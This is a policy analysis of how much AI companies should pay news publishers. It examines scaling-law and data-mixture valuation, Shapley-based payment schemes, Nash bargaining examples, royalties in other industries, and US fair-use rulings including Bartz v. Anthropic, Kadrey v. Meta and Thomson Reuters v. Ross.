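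The method uses a scaling law and economic theory to calculate the total payment, then divides it among sources according to the data mixture, which is the proportion of training passages the developer chooses to draw from each source. Developers already fit scaling laws when they plan a model. If a developer draws more heavily on quality journalism than on social media comments, the method treats this as evidence that the journalism is worth more and uses the proportions to measure the difference.

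In a hypothetical example of how the payment could be divided, a developer owes $100 million for data. It draws 10% of its training text from journalism and 20% from social media, so journalism receives $10 million and social media $20 million. But the journalism consists of 50 billion unique tokens and the social media of 800 billion. Journalism therefore earns $200,000 per billion tokens, eight times the $25,000 for social media, because the developer used it more heavily relative to its size.

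RadicalxChange, an organisation that Weyl founded, argues for the proposal in *Two Radical Ways to Share AI Ownership* (2026). Payments would go mainly to data that measurably improves a model, which would also show creators what kind of work was worth producing. RadicalxChange says the money would neither be split into tiny payments to everybody nor become a windfall for big publishers. Weyl commented on the essay, so it is not independent support for the idea.

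Weyl and Castro Fernandez also say that industry leaders have known of low-cost methods since at least 2021, and cite documents from a lawsuit against Anthropic. One is an internal memo that proposed giving data producers a fraction of the profits from models they had helped to train, somewhat like shares in each model. RadicalxChange's *Anthropic's Unsealed Memo Validates Data Dignity* (2026) attributed the memo to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, but RadicalxChange's later essay says the author is unknown. Notes in the margins show that Amodei and two colleagues, Chris Olah and Andy Jones, took the memo seriously.

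The memo shows that people inside a leading AI company considered paying for data early on. It gives little support to Mather's percentages, because a share of profit is very different from a share of revenue. If a company has $10 billion in revenue and $9 billion in costs, 20% of its profit is $200 million and 20% of its revenue is $2 billion. A company that made a loss would owe nothing if it paid a share of profit.

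Nobody outside Mather has shown that its model follows the same reasoning. Guaglione mentions no data mixtures, and without something similar Mather would have no obvious way to separate publishers' share from everyone else's. Its 15% to 35% could be the share of revenue due to all training data, in which case publishers would be entitled to only part of it, or it could be publishers' share alone, in which case the total for data must be larger. Even if half of all revenue were due to data, which is a generous assumption, publishers would have to supply 30% of the data's value to be due 15% of revenue, and 70% to be due 35%.

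### What data mixtures can measure

The second half of the proposal works only if developers choose their mixtures according to what each source contributes, and often they don't. In their survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining*, Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026) report that a common default is to draw on each source in proportion to its size. A source's weight then reflects only how much text it contains. Payment per token would be the same for every source, so in the example above social media would receive 16 times as much as journalism.

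Other developers adjust the proportions with a simple formula. For some multilingual models, including XLM-R and mT5, they raised each language's share of the text to the power of 0.3 and rescaled the results to add up to 100%. With only two languages, one that had 10% of the text would supply 34% of the training samples. They did this so that large languages would not dominate small ones, without first measuring what each language added to the model.

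Newer methods do measure it. Shukor, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*, extend the Chinchilla formula to include the proportion h of each source:

L = E + 1/(C1·h1^g1 + ... + Ck·hk^gk) + A/N^a + B/D^b

The constants C and g describe how much each of the k sources helps and how quickly that help tails off as the source's share of the blend grows. The researchers trained language models with 412 million to 1.4 billion parameters on different blends of seven sources. They used the formula to predict the error of models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters on blends they had not used to fit it. The predictions were off by about 0.3% on web text from the C4 collection and by 1.2% on computer code from GitHub.

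This is accurate enough to help a developer choose a data mixture, but calculating payments requires more precision. If a model's error is about 2, a prediction that is off by 1% is off by 0.02, which is nearly as much as Chinchilla's error would rise if it were trained on half as much data. Part of the prediction error would cancel out when a developer compared two similar mixtures, but a formula with errors of this size still couldn't detect the contribution of a single newspaper.

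The best mixture also depends on the aim. Shukor and colleagues predict error on a chosen type of text, and the proportions that minimise it on code differ from those for encyclopedia articles. So a source has no single weight, and the payment for it would change if the developer decided to compete for programmers as customers. In a second version of the formula, which lets the sources interact with scale, the best mixture also changes with model size and the amount of data, so a price from one generation of models might not suit the next.

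A further difficulty is that sources affect each other's usefulness. *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy* (Hamidieh, 2026) estimated how much pairs of sources help or hinder each other. Models trained on the mixtures predicted to be best and worst then performed in that order. Even if such effects are real and stable, they don't settle how to divide the money. If programming manuals are twice as useful to a model also trained on code, the extra value comes from the combination, which doesn't determine whether the manuals' writers or the programmers should be paid for it.

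Dai and Zheng propose that these interactions arise because sources share basic skills, such as grammar and simple logic, but differ in their specialised knowledge, and a model has limited capacity to learn it all. In their theory, the best mixture also gives more weight to sources that are harder to learn. Payment by weight would therefore depend on difficulty as well as value. If two sources were equally useful to customers, the one that the model needs more examples to learn from could be paid more.

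Developers now choose their mix of training data to get a good model. If the mix determined which sources they had to pay, and some sources had agreed to accept less, developers would have a reason to use those sources more heavily. They could also relabel their categories, for example by counting news stories on a general website as ordinary web text. To check for this, outsiders would have to audit training runs that companies treat as trade secrets.

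None of this rules out rough payments by category, and other methods of valuation are becoming cheaper. Calculating the exact Shapley value for 30 sources requires valuing more than a billion combinations, each of which would in principle need its own trained model. *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation* (2026) proves that when there are many owners, a much simpler expression approximates the value of one owner's dataset. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) uses small stand-in models to estimate how much a dataset would improve a large one. It describes a market in which sellers cannot justify their prices and buyers cannot check whether premium data improves their models. These methods weaken the argument that valuation must cost more than it is worth, but they measure improvements to a model, which someone would still have to convert into dollars.

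### Whose data it is, and what could replace it

Shukor and colleagues' language experiment used seven sources: scientific papers from arXiv, books, GitHub code, the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, Wikipedia, and two large collections of web pages. News had no category of its own, so newspaper and magazine articles would mostly be in the web collections, along with shop listings, personal blogs and copied text. Dividing the data this way could show what web pages were worth as a group, but publishers and everyone else on the web would still have to agree on how to split the money.

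*Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026), a discussion paper from the European think tank Open Future, argues that even a well-functioning licensing market cannot reach most of the content in training data. The paper came out two days before Mather's estimate and proposes a collective payment tied to training, under EU law. Its argument suggests that data could account for a large share of a model's value, while the content a publishers' collective could license accounted for only a small share.

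The Chinchilla formula can give a rough estimate of how much a model would suffer if such a collective withheld its data. The earlier comparison with Meta's total used a generous figure for members' share, 5 trillion of the 15 trillion tokens behind Llama 3. If all the members withdrew at once, the error of the 70-billion-parameter model would rise by 0.005 under the refitted formula. Meta could offset that by making the model about 20% larger. Training would then cost less because there would be less text to process, but running the model would cost about 20% more. This estimate extends the formula far beyond the experiments used to fit it and assumes that members' pages are no better than the rest.

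Publishers' pages may well be better than the rest of the training data, and quality can matter more than quantity. Bilmes and colleagues tested this with ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. They chose subsets by how well the images represented the whole collection, keeping the number of images per category equal. Small, well-chosen subsets gave better results than large, poorly chosen ones at every training budget they tried, and the large, poorly chosen subsets eventually made the models worse as training went on. These were image models, so the size of the effect may not carry over to text. But the result undermines any estimate that values data by token count alone. If edited and fact-checked articles are much more useful than average web text, publishers' share of the value would exceed their share of the tokens.

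Developers can also get more from good text by reusing it. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, a paper by Apple researchers, reports that developers can repeat scarce data 15 to 20 times in training when the rest of the mixture is plentiful, though each repeat adds less than the last. This makes a good archive more valuable, since it can fill a larger part of the mixture than its size suggests. It also makes developers less dependent on new archives, because they can reuse the ones they have.

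How much a developer loses when a publisher withdraws depends heavily on what the developer can use instead. If text of the same quality replaces a news site's, the formula predicts no loss. Replacements are easy to find for text that teaches grammar, reasoning and general knowledge. This fits Dai and Zheng's theory, which treats such skills as common to most sources. A model can learn to write English from public-domain books and learn how people talk about mortgages from forum posts. But these sources are little use for last year's court rulings or the finances of a small town, where a local newspaper may have published the only account.

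A model can learn facts that a newspaper reported from other people's writing about them. The developer may therefore lose little by removing the original article from its training data if it keeps a Wikipedia page based on it. But neither text would exist if the newspaper had never done the reporting. Calculations that remove existing data one source at a time take the supply of information as given, so they can put a low value on reporting that many other sources depend on. This is a good reason to think that society should pay for journalism, but it does not mean that an individual AI company would lose revenue by refusing to pay.

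Developers can also train on synthetic data, meaning text or images that a model has produced or altered. Some of the image collections in Shukor and colleagues' experiments had captions rewritten by a model, which improved the descriptions but added no new photographs. A model could similarly get more training material from one article by turning it into many practice questions, but it could not find out what happened at a council meeting that nobody covered. Synthetic data is a better substitute in mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check whether an answer is right.

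The owners of web text are much harder to replace as a group than individually. Sag concludes that developers could not train leading models on public-domain and licensed text alone. This suggests that the open web's text is very valuable as a whole, though any one site's text could be worth almost nothing. Mather's percentages concern a few thousand publishers, a group between those two extremes. Scaling laws that treat all text alike are almost no help in judging how distinctive those publishers' text is.

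### Retrieval

Yahoo pays to license content that its answer service fetches, so the value of training data is only indirectly relevant to the licence. In the Chinchilla formula, an article is a few hundred or a few thousand tokens among trillions, so its effect is far too small to measure. When a model retrieves pages to answer a question, the same article may be one of ten that it reads, and the answer may be wrong without it.

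The scaling law does not account for information a model looks up when it answers a question. D counts the tokens used to train the model, and L measures how well the model predicts text without looking anything up. If Mather's percentages come from such a law, they could be too low for an answer service because they leave out fresh and local information. They could also be too high, because several outlets usually report the same event and a service can use whichever it is free to fetch. The training calculation cannot be used to determine which error is larger.

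The value of retrieved pages is easier to study than the value of training data. To measure what a newspaper adds to training, a developer would have to retrain the model without it. An answer service can run the same question with and without a retrieved page and compare the answers, at very little cost. It could also hide one publisher's pages from a random sample of users for a month and see whether they asked fewer questions or clicked on fewer advertisements. Unlike a scaling law, that experiment would directly measure the effect on revenue.

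Some companies have begun to pay on this basis. *Compensation Design* (2026) describes Index, a scheme from Parallel, a start-up building a search engine for AI agents. Index estimates each source's Shapley value when agents use its work and pays accordingly. The choice of rule matters when sources can substitute for each other. Suppose an agent fetches two articles, either of which would be enough to answer the question. Removing just one leaves the answer as good as before, so each article has a marginal value of zero, and a rule based on marginal value would pay neither publisher. The Shapley value gives each article half the credit.

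The same paper cites work by Harris, Prasad and Trockman (2026) on dividing credit among the creators whose material a model is given to answer a question. They use a rule called the least core, which limits how far any group's share of the credit can fall below the group's joint contribution. This would suit publishers that worry about being pressured into deals one at a time. Both rules can divide the value of an answer, but someone must first decide what that value is.

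That could be less than the content's importance suggests. A user may open an answer service out of habit, ask ten questions that need no news and one that does, and see the same number of advertisements whether or not the service can answer the eleventh. But a service that couldn't answer it might lose the user. Pachal argues that services should pay for the library behind their answers as well as for the articles that appear in them. This makes some economic sense, because a service benefits from being able to look things up even on days when it doesn't, and a count of citations would miss that benefit.

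### Revenue from coding agents

The revenue Mather started from includes what programmers and their employers pay for coding agents, which write, run and correct software with little supervision. Publishers have a weaker claim to this money because the models behind these agents learn programming largely from code, technical documentation and forums, and are then trained further on tasks that a computer can check automatically.

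Publishers contribute something to coding agents, which learn to understand instructions in ordinary English partly from articles. Publishers of programming books have a stronger claim than newspapers do. But if Dai and Zheng are right that most sources teach the same basic language skills, other text could supply most of what newspapers contribute to coding.

This greatly affects the percentages. Suppose, for illustration, that half of an AI company's revenue came from coding agents and that publishers were due 2% of that half. They would have to be due 28% of the other half to reach 15% of the company's total revenue. To reach 35%, they would need 68% of the other half, which would also have to cover the cost of answering its customers' questions.

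## From the value of content to a price for it

Suppose an AI company has $100 million a year in revenue when it can use publishers' content and would have $70 million without it, so the content adds $30 million. The most the company would pay is usually less than that, because without the content it would have fewer customers and spend less on computing. The price it agrees to will be lower still, unless the publishers can claim the whole gain. A scaling law can at best help estimate the added revenue.

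In older cultural industries, negotiation has usually settled the price. *Remuneration for cultural content used by AI systems* (Farchy and Blain, 2025) is an economics report for the CSPLA, the council that advises France's culture ministry on copyright. It found that creators' shares mostly reflect professional custom and the relative power of the two sides, with no single rule based on economic calculation. Farchy and Blain think AI companies and rights holders should negotiate over whole catalogues instead of individual works, which is also the ILC's approach.

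### One publisher withdraws, then all of them

Suppose the $30 million depends on 3,000 publishers whose content overlaps heavily. If one publisher withdraws, the company still has the other 2,999 and loses, say, $1,000 a year. It would pay that publisher at most $1,000, and an equal split of the gain would give the publisher $500. If every publisher negotiated separately like this, the company would pay $1.5 million in total. If all 3,000 withdrew together, it would lose $30 million, and an equal split would give them $15 million. The content is the same in both cases, but the company has far fewer substitutes for it when all the publishers withdraw together.

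In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a group of authors sued Meta for copyright infringement over the training of its Llama models on books from pirate libraries. An expert witness for Meta reportedly said that a single book changed the models' performance on standard benchmarks by less than 0.06%, which was no different from noise. On that evidence, an author negotiating alone would have almost no bargaining power.

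The figure is much weaker evidence about books as a group. Two models trained on the same data can differ slightly by chance, so such an experiment can miss a small but real effect. The result also depends on model size, training length and the choice of benchmark. Multiplying the figure by the number of books doesn't work either, because at 0.06% each, about 1,700 books would account for a model's entire score.

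Standard benchmarks may also fail to measure what a model learns from a particular book. *The economics of copyright and AI* (Peukert, 2025), a study for the European Parliament, cites evidence that models respond better to questions about copyrighted books when those books were in their training data. The improvement is greater for less popular books, probably because fewer other texts discuss them.

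The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California wrote in its order in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* that a model's performance depends on the amount and quality of its training data. Meta had tried to license books from publishers but gave up because this proved harder than expected, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's summary of the case, *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025). The attempt suggests that Meta thought books as a group had some value.

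Besides overlap, publishers face the problem that information costs almost nothing to copy, so competition among sellers pushes its price towards zero, however much it cost to produce. Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) make this point in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*. They want journalists, researchers and other producers to bargain together, and ask competition authorities to clarify that this is legal. Prewitt works at RadicalxChange, the organisation that promotes Weyl's payment scheme.

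Publishers that withdraw their content together still cannot remove old articles from a model that has already learned from them, so they can put more pressure on a company that needs new articles for retrieval. Vincent and colleagues also advise producers to stop AI companies from getting the same information by other routes without negotiating for it.

### A bargaining example

Economists often model such negotiations with the Nash bargaining solution, named after the mathematician John Nash. It selects the fee that maximises the product of the two sides' gains, measuring each side's gain against what it would have if the talks failed. In the example, the company would have $70 million without a deal, and $100 million minus the fee with one. If the publishers would get nothing without a deal, their gain is the fee itself, F. In millions of dollars, the product is:

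F × (30 − F)

This is largest when F is 15, so the fee is 15% of revenue, the bottom of Mather's range. For the same method to give a fee of 35%, the company's revenue would have to fall by 70% without the catalogue.

The equal split is an assumption. A more general version gives publishers a share of the gain, α, which represents their bargaining power, and includes the amount d that they would keep by refusing a deal:

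F = d + α × (30 − d)

Suppose licensing would cost publishers $10 million a year in advertising and subscriptions because people would read AI answers instead of visiting their sites. With equal bargaining power, the fee would rise to $20 million, which covers this loss and half of the remaining gain. But publishers may not get this increase if their readers are leaving anyway, because refusing a licence would not bring those readers back.

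Now suppose the collective represents only half of the useful content, and the company can already use the other half under separate deals. If both halves cover much the same subjects, losing one might only reduce revenue to $94 million. The collective would then get $3 million. If the owners of the other half had negotiated on the same terms, they would also have got $3 million, so publishers would receive a total of $6 million instead of $15 million.

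The opposite happens when a company needs both halves. A legal research service might be useless if it lacked either court reports or commentary on them. Losing either would then cost it $30 million, so each owner could get $15 million and the company would gain nothing from the two licences together. Such a company would prefer to deal with one collective. General news and web pages overlap too much for most publishers to have this kind of power.

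Members who also sell separately weaken a collective even if it covers everything, and the ILC lets its members do this. Suppose that after talks broke down, the company could bring its revenue back to $97 million by signing up enough members one by one for a total of $6 million. The collective licence would then add only $3 million. An equal split would give publishers $7.5 million, which is the $6 million they could have earned anyway plus half of the $3 million.

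These calculations all assume that a company without a licence stops using the content. If it can keep using the content for free, either because the law allows it or because nobody can stop it, it would still earn $100 million without a deal, so a deal would add no revenue to divide. If the company expects a 50% chance of being able to do this and faces no damages, its expected revenue without a deal is $85 million, and an equal split gives a fee of $7.5 million.

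### When computing takes much of the revenue

The example so far leaves out the company's costs. If computing costs are 60% of revenue and fall in proportion to it, losing $30 million of revenue reduces profit by only $12 million. The company would pay at most $12 million for the licence, and an equal split of that amount would set the fee at $6 million. The table shows the fee, as a percentage of revenue, for other combinations.

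| Revenue lost without the catalogue | No computing costs | Computing takes 40% of revenue | Computing takes 60% of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 15% | 9% | 6% |
| 50% | 25% | 15% | 10% |
| 70% | 35% | 21% | 14% |
| 100% | 50% | 30% | 20% |

With computing costs at 60% of revenue, an equal split could not produce a 35% fee, even if the company would lose all its customers without the catalogue. The fee would be higher if the company could keep its customers without the catalogue but had to charge them less, because its computing costs would not fall.

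A company negotiating a licence for an existing product has already paid to train the model, so training costs do not reduce what the licence is worth to it. But the company must eventually recover those costs if it is to build another model. Peukert cites estimates by Cottier and colleagues that staff account for 29% to 49% of the cost of developing a leading model, hardware for 47% to 65% and energy for 2% to 6%. These estimates include data only through the computing needed to process it, so a fee of 15% of revenue would be a large new expense.

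A fee on revenue can also make some customers unprofitable, depending on how much the AI company spends on computing to serve them. If a service earns $1 from a customer and spends 70 cents on computing, it has 30 cents left before the fee. A 15% fee reduces this to 15 cents, and a 35% fee turns it into a loss of 5 cents. A rival that spends 20 cents on computing would still have 45 cents left after the higher fee.

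Companies could raise their prices to cover part of the fee. How much they can raise them depends on whether their rivals also pay the fee and on how many customers would switch to a free model or stop using AI.

### Revenue shares in other industries

Music streaming shows that a service can survive while paying out most of its revenue. Farchy and Blain report that Spotify keeps about 30% of its revenue, though their 2023 figures, $9.5 billion paid out of $12.5 billion, imply that it kept 24%. But music is nearly all that Spotify sells, and streaming a song takes little computing. An AI company has to generate each answer, and many of its customers want help with work unrelated to the news.

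American radio stations pay much less for songs, roughly 2% of revenue to each of ASCAP and BMI, although many play music all day. ASCAP and BMI must license any station that asks, and a federal court sets the fee if the two sides cannot agree. Neither organisation can therefore threaten to withhold its songs. The low rate reflects this weak bargaining position as well as the value of the music.

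ProRata, a start-up that runs an AI answer service on licensed content, splits its revenue equally with publishers. That share is well above Mather's range, but a new company has little revenue to give up and needs publishers' content to launch its product. Half of $10 million in revenue is only $5 million, far less than the $100 million that publishers would get from 1% of $10 billion. ProRata's offer shows that an AI company can build a business around an equal split, but it doesn't show that a company with other products and large computing bills would accept one.

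Only six of the 73 publicly disclosed data deals examined in *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (Jia, Oala and colleagues, 2026) mention sharing revenue with the people who produced the data. News publishers have often accepted a lump sum, and the disclosed terms do not appear to include payments that rise with use or with the AI company's revenue.

The size of a payment also depends on which revenue the percentage applies to. French authors, for example, receive on average about 10% of bookstore revenue from their books, not from everything the shop sells. Farchy and Blain note that copyright payments generally exclude revenue with only a distant connection to the works, such as the sale of sweets in cinemas. That principle would exclude much of an AI company's revenue from coding agents.

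SACEM, the French collective for songwriters and music publishers, varies its rates in a similar way. A hairdresser who plays background music pays a much lower percentage of revenue than a nightclub, whose business depends on music. Farchy and Blain suggest doing the same for AI, with three levels of payment:

- **Basic**, for general-purpose models, where other data could replace the protected works.
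- **Intermediate**, for specialised cultural or media products that need the works but do not compete with them.
- **High**, for specialised products whose output can replace human work, such as an illustration generator.

They assign no percentages to these levels and would let rights holders propose them. Their scheme is based on what the finished product does. They reject separate prices for training and retrieval because they fear that a company would buy content cheaply for training and then use it for something more valuable, which outsiders would struggle to detect. A general chatbot is hard to classify under this scheme because it can help with an insurance claim in one conversation and replace a visit to a newspaper in the next.

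Farchy and Blain would also charge businesses that build products on other companies' models, because those businesses earn much of the revenue. This could count the same money twice. If an answer service earns $100 and pays $40 of it to the company that supplies its model, a 15% fee on each company's revenue would bring publishers $21, or 21% of what customers paid.

The closest comparison in their report comes from web search. In 2023, economist Ernst Fehr's consulting firm estimated what Google should pay Swiss media for showing their content in search results. The firm started from 1 billion Swiss francs of revenue and attributed 55% to searches related to news. It then estimated from an experiment that 70% of people would not have used Google for these searches without summaries of press articles. This left 385 million francs, of which the firm assigned 40%, or 154 million, to the media.

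The result is 15.4% of revenue, just inside Mather's range. But it depends on news accounting for more than half of the revenue. If only 10% of a chatbot's revenue came from news-related questions and the other percentages stayed the same, the media's share would be 2.8%. Farchy and Blain consider the method open to dispute and warn against applying it to other services.

### A fee that pays for new work

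Peukert asks what payment would be best for society as a whole, including the people who use AI, rather than what publishers could get. He argues that paying for existing works cannot increase their number, so a fee should aim to keep people creating new ones. He cites four studies of stock photo platforms as evidence that AI can discourage contributors. In several cases contributions fell by about a fifth, for instance after a platform supplied its photos for AI training or began to accept AI-generated images.

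In his model, AI becomes more valuable to users when developers can train on more of the existing works and when enough new works arrive to replace those that go out of date. He assumes that existing works lose about 1.5% of their value each month. A royalty on AI companies' sales pays creators to keep producing new works. Once they produce enough, a higher royalty only raises prices and administrative costs. Setting the royalty slightly too high does less harm than setting it too low, because a shortage of new work makes AI worse for every user.

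Peukert compares four policies using estimates of how much Americans value AI. The total annual benefit, after costs, is $98.8 billion under a statutory licence with the best royalty. It is $84.6 billion when creators and AI companies negotiate with equal power, $79.8 billion when companies can use everything for free, and $73.9 billion when they can use everything except works whose owners opt out. Negotiated licences produce less benefit than the statutory licence mainly because users pay much more.

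Creators would rank the policies very differently. Under the statutory licence, they receive about $2.2 billion but spend almost all of it on producing additional works, which leaves them with only $3 million. Negotiated licences leave them with $32.2 billion. A collective that represents its members' financial interests would therefore have good reason to oppose the policy Peukert recommends.

Peukert calls the best royalty modest, but it gives creators $2.2 billion and leaves AI companies $2.3 billion, which implies a rate of about half of the companies' sales. When the two sides negotiate, the implied rate is about 96%. These rates are far above Mather's, but they result from assumptions that make royalties unusually easy to pay. Peukert set the companies' American revenue at only about $2.25 billion a year, while users valued AI at tens of billions. In his equations, a royalty of half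 of sales nearly doubles the price but reduces use by only about 1%. The equations also leave out the cost of serving users, so the companies keep about as much as they would without a royalty.

The dollar amount is more informative than the percentage, because the percentage needed to support new work would fall as AI revenue grew, unless the cost of that work grew just as fast. If AI sales were ten times as large and the additional works still cost $2.2 billion, a royalty of about 5% would cover them. Keeping the percentage fixed would pay creators ten times as much.

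Even the dollar amount is rough, because Peukert bases the cost of a new work on an estimate for producing a song and the decline in creation on data from a photography site. A newspaper investigation may cost far more, and journalists may respond differently to payment. He says the figures illustrate how the model works and are not policy advice, and he provides an online tool for trying other assumptions.

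### An intermediary for overlapping work

Dai, Farboodi and colleagues (2026) examine in *Market Design for AI* why creators who sell separately earn too little even when copyright is strong and negotiating costs nothing. In their model, a single AI company buys content from many creators to work out the best answer to a question. Each creator's work contains individual errors, which effort can reduce, and a bias or convention that creators share to varying degrees. Because their work overlaps, each creator who sells also gives the company part of what the others offer, which lowers the price for everyone. Dai and colleagues compare this to several outlets reporting the same story, where the first report is very valuable and the rest add almost nothing.

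The company sets the prices, and this discourages original work in particular. Suppose that each unit of a creator's effort adds $1 to the company's revenue, and that h units cost the creator h²/2 dollars. Their combined gain is largest at one unit, where the cost of a little more effort equals the revenue it adds. If the company pays p dollars per unit, the creator supplies p units, and the company makes p − p² dollars. The company makes the most when it pays 50 cents per unit, so the creator supplies half a unit, which is half the amount that would maximize their combined gain.

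For creators whose work closely resembles everyone else's, the figure approaches 79% in a large market. Dai and colleagues call this difference an "originality penalty". The term means that the low price reduces effort more where effort would have been most useful, not that the company pays less per unit for original work.

The problem grows over time in a second version of the model. As AI improves, creators who are less original rely on it more and their work becomes more alike, which lowers the price the company will pay for any content. Original creators may then leave the market. If they all do, the AI's quality reaches a ceiling that no amount of similar work can raise.

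Dai and colleagues propose an intermediary that would negotiate for all creators. It could restore the best level of effort by charging $1 per unit, but in the example the creator would then receive the company's entire gain. The intermediary therefore adds a fixed payment to the unit price and adjusts it until both sides benefit. At one unit of effort, the content is worth $1 and costs 50 cents to produce, leaving a gain of 50 cents. With equal bargaining power, the company pays 75 cents, which covers the creator's costs and half the gain. The creator thus receives three quarters of the content's value, compared with half in the earlier example, where the publishers had already paid for the work.

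The proof requires an intermediary that knows how original each creator is, can verify the quality of the work and always acts in creators' interests. The proof also takes each side's bargaining power as given, so it supports collective negotiation but not any particular percentage. Unlike this design, the ILC's reported rules pay publishers according to how an AI product uses and credits their content, with no extra payment for information that nobody else has.

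Dai and colleagues leave open whether creators would join a licensing collective and stay in it voluntarily, or whether the law would have to require it. A creator who expects the others to hold out for a high price may do better by selling separately. Dai and colleagues add that collective negotiation would probably need a statutory exemption from U.S. antitrust law, which restricts agreements on prices between competitors.

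## Whether AI companies can be made to pay

Publishers can put pressure on an AI company by suing it for using their work without a licence or by blocking its crawlers.

In the earlier example, a company earns $100 million with publishers' content and $70 million without it, and an even chance of being allowed to use the content for free cut the fee from $15 million to $7.5 million. Suppose that if the company lost in court, it would also owe $20 million for each year of unlicensed use. Without a deal, the company can then expect to keep $75 million and publishers can expect to receive $10 million. A deal would raise their combined total by $15 million. If they split that gain equally, the fee is the publishers' $10 million plus half the gain, or $17.5 million.

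Damages can raise the yearly fee only up to a point. If they came to more than $30 million a year, the company would do better to stop using the content, and the fee would go back to $15 million. But the company cannot undo past copying, so lawsuits may raise one-off settlements more than the price of a licence.

A collective may also be unable to sue. Under U.S. law, only the owner of a right or someone with an exclusive licence to it can sue over it. The ILC lets members sell the same rights elsewhere, so it would probably need them to sue, as ASCAP does. American owners must register a work with the Copyright Office before they sue, and they can usually claim fixed statutory damages only if they registered it before the copying began. Many small websites have never registered anything, so they pose much less legal risk to an AI company than a large newspaper does.

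### Fair use and training

When a company claims fair use, the judge weighs the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much the company copied, and the effect on the market for the work. In AI cases, the purpose and the market effect usually matter most. Copying is more likely to be fair if it is "transformative", meaning it serves a new purpose, and less likely if it costs the owner money. Judges disagree about whether the owner's loss includes the fee an AI company could have paid to train on the work. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (Jurcys and Fenwick, 2026) cites a count of 97 US copyright suits against AI companies by late March 2026. Few have produced a ruling on fair use.

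In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued Anthropic over books it had used to train its Claude models. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that the training was fair use. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* explains that he analysed the training separately from Anthropic's storage of pirated books in a central library. He allowed Anthropic to scan printed books it had bought, but not to build a permanent library from pirated copies.

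Statutory damages run from $750 to $150,000 per work, so a trial over Anthropic's library of pirated books could have ruined the company. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books, and to destroy the pirated files. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* that the court approved the settlement in July 2026, and calls it a benchmark for developers that train on unlicensed material.

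Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement is a poor benchmark for a licence fee. Anthropic made a one-off payment for pirating the books, and the settlement gives it no right to train on them in future. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, $1.5 billion is 15% of one year's sales, which is the bottom of Mather's range. A 15% licence would cost that much every year, and more as the company's revenue grew.

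Alsup's ruling on training suggests a much lower price. If a developer may train on any book it has bought, it needs to pay at most for one copy and the scanning. The equivalent for a newspaper might be a single subscription, although a publisher can ban AI training in its subscription terms.

Two days after Alsup's decision, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta*, brought by 13 authors. He considered the training transformative but thought such training would still be illegal in many cases, because a model can produce endless competing works, diluting the market for the originals. The authors lost because they barely argued this point and had no good evidence for it. His decision leaves the argument open to later plaintiffs, including publishers who can show that AI answers are replacing visits to their sites.

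Neither judge accepted lost training fees as harm. Chhabria found the argument circular, because an owner loses a fee only if the law already requires one. If other courts agree, the ILC could sign dozens of licences without strengthening its members' claim that AI companies need a licence to train on their work.

Winning in court would not automatically entitle a copyright owner to a percentage of revenue either. Besides statutory damages, the owner can claim its actual losses and the profit the copier made from infringing. To claim that profit, the owner only has to prove the copier's revenue. The copier can then subtract its costs and any profit it can show came from other sources, such as its engineering. A company that loses money might owe nothing under this rule, even if publishers' content brought in a large share of its sales.

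### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

The first U.S. appeals court ruling on AI training and fair use came on 29 September 2026, as Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* reports. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write headnotes, short summaries of the points of law in a court opinion. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, built a search engine that answered legal questions with passages from court opinions. It trained the system on about 25,000 memos that contractors had written for it, each with a question and four to six passages rated from great to irrelevant. The contractors based the questions on thousands of Westlaw headnotes.

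The appeal in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* concerned 2,243 Westlaw headnotes that the trial judge found Ross's contractors had plainly copied. Circuit Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) called it "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Her court held that the headnotes were original enough for copyright and that Ross had not made fair use of them, because it wanted to compete directly with Westlaw and used them for a very similar purpose. Ross had advertised itself against Westlaw at similar prices, and some law firms had switched to it.

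Publishers can use parts of this ruling. If copyright protects a headnote, which Westlaw's editors try to keep under 800 characters, it will protect most news articles. Thomson Reuters had also trained its own AI search tool on the headnotes, much as a publisher might build a chatbot from its archive. And the court ruled against Ross even though its product did not show users the headnotes, only passages from court opinions, which anyone may copy.

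The trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, had gone further on licensing. According to Skadden's *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case* (2025), his 2025 decision counted against Ross its failure to rule out a potential market for licensing training data. This is the opposite of Chhabria's position, and it puts the burden on the AI company. Mills reads the appeal ruling as a general rule that training is not fair use wherever a licensing market exists or is emerging. Montgomery-Reeves's summary of the appeal ruling is much narrower because it relies on direct competition and similar purposes.

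The facts of the case also limit the ruling's reach. Jahner (2026), in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, notes that Ross's system was not generative, that headnotes involve relatively little creativity, and that Ross competed with Westlaw more directly than a chatbot competes with most of its sources. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the judges stressed this was not a generative AI case, though copyright lawyers expect litigants to test the ruling's reasoning in generative AI cases almost immediately. The decision binds federal courts in Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, but not in New York or California, where plaintiffs have brought most of the large AI cases.

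Five months earlier, the same appeals court had favoured UpCodes, an online database of building codes, which had republished private technical standards that legislators had written into law. Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* notes that the court found even this word-for-word copying probably fair, partly because the standards' owner had not proved that UpCodes was taking its customers. Publishers will therefore need figures on lost readers and lost sales.

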